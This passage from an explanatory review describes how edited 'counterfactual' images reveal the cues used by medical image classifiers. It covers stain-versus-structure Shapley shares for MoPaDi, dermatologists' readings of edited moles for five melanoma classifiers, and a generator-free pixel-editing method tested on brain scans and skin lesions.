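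Žigutytė and colleagues asked pathologists to name what changed in MoPaDi's edited tissue. When the edits turned tumour into healthy bowel lining, dark and misshapen nuclei disappeared and mucus-producing cells appeared. The pathologists chose from a prepared list of features, so they could miss a change that wasn't on it.

The study also separated stain from structure, using the Shapley formula with only two players. For each pair of original and edited pictures, the researchers made two hybrids. One had the original structure with the edited picture's stain, and the other had the edited structure with the original stain. Suppose the original scores 0, the hybrid with the new stain 1, the hybrid with the new structure 5, and the fully edited picture 8:

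stain's share = ½ [(1 − 0) + (8 − 5)] = 2

structure's share = ½ [(5 − 0) + (8 − 1)] = 6

The shares add up to the total change of 8. For a classifier that predicts microsatellite instability, a genetic marker in bowel cancer, most of the change came from structure. The software can't separate stain from structure perfectly, so the shares are approximate. Still, this explanation assigns a number to colour itself, which none of the tissue heatmaps could do.

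### What dermatologists saw in edited moles

The most thorough use of edited images to find colour and texture cues is in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues. They examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained one generator on ordinary photographs and another on close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin.

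Each generator made two versions of a picture, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words.

| Attribute | Where | What the edits suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment | Lesion | The most common difference for all five classifiers, and usually a sign of malignancy |
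| Number of colours | Lesion | More colours usually pointed to malignancy |
| Irregular network of pigment | Lesion | Three classifiers used it in close-ups |
| Pinker tint | Surrounding skin | Pointed to benign or malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Skin grooves | Surrounding skin | Pointed to benign for two classifiers |
| Darker skin or shadow | Surrounding skin | Pointed to malignancy for all five in ordinary photographs |

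Dermatologists also use the lesion's pigment and colours. The pink tint is more worrying because it often covered the whole picture and probably came from the lighting or the camera's colour balance.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the pink tint by shifting the colour of all 20,260 close-ups by set amounts and recording how each classifier's output changed. Making the images pinker shifted the output towards benign for one classifier, DeepDerm, and towards malignant for an app called Scanoma, in line with the dermatologists' findings. This is strong evidence because the colour shift didn't involve the generator. They couldn't do the same for most other attributes, since no existing tool could reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

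### Changes that come from the generator

A generator may make changes that aren't needed to change the classifier's prediction, like the faint background changes that misled people in the Peeky study. DeGrave and colleagues found one cause in the method they started from, which trained the generator to make edited pictures resemble real pictures with the target prediction. The generator could therefore copy anything typical of those pictures. The team changed the training so that an edited picture only had to resemble a real picture, whatever its prediction. This removes one cause of irrelevant changes, but some may remain.

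Even when every change in an edited image affects the classifier's output, several changes often occur together. ModelDerm, another of the five classifiers, had wrongly classified a melanoma as benign. In the edited version it classified as malignant, the lesion was paler, the redness was stronger and there was less hair. Comparing the two images doesn't show how much each change contributed, or whether one alone would have been enough.

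The darker skin in the malignant versions is even harder to interpret. It could represent a darker skin tone, dimmer lighting or a different camera setting, and the generator may not separate them. DeGrave and colleagues find all of these possibilities concerning, because cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly. But a developer might need more pictures of dark skin to address one and more varied lighting to address another.

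Hybrid pictures and simple edits can separate some of these changes. It makes sense to use a generator to find possible cues that nobody had thought of, then confirm each one with an edit that changes nothing else.

### Editing without a second black box

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that a generator explains one black box with another. If an edited picture looks odd, it may be hard to tell whether the oddity comes from the classifier or the generator. Their method, published in September 2026, needs no generator. To edit a scan that the classifier called healthy, it does the following:

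1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier called diseased.
2. Look up the smallest set of that scan's pixels that is enough for the "diseased" answer, which separate software finds in advance by covering parts of the scan.
3. List the values of those pixels in order.
4. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan and move each pixel inside it one step towards the nearest value on the list.
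5. If the answer doesn't change, take larger steps, then try a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions. A stronger version of the method uses pixels both sufficient and necessary for the "diseased" answer. It flipped the classifier's answer for 85% of the brain scans while staying within 0.25 of the original on a measure of visible difference, where 0 means identical. For skin lesions, it flipped the answer for 67% within a looser limit of 0.48. GANterfactual and MoPaDi did worse at small distances, although both flipped the answer for more of the skin pictures when larger changes were allowed. GANterfactual's edited pictures were also much more alike than the originals were, which suggests it had learned to turn every picture into roughly the same one.

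An edit can stay close to the original image and still be hard to understand. Kelly and colleagues argue that an edit needn't look like a real disease, because a meaningless change that alters the classifier's answer reveals a fault in the classifier. This is reasonable for finding faults, but dropping that requirement removes some protection against adversarial edits. Taking the values from a real scan limits the possible changes but doesn't rule out adversarial ones.

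The method is also poorly suited to texture. The list in step 3 contains the pixels' values but not their arrangement, so it can transfer a brightness to the healthy scan but not a pattern. Because the method looks for the smallest rectangle that works, it tends to find a local change even if a tint over the whole picture would also flip the answer. Kelly and colleagues have yet to test whether clinicians find the edited pictures useful.
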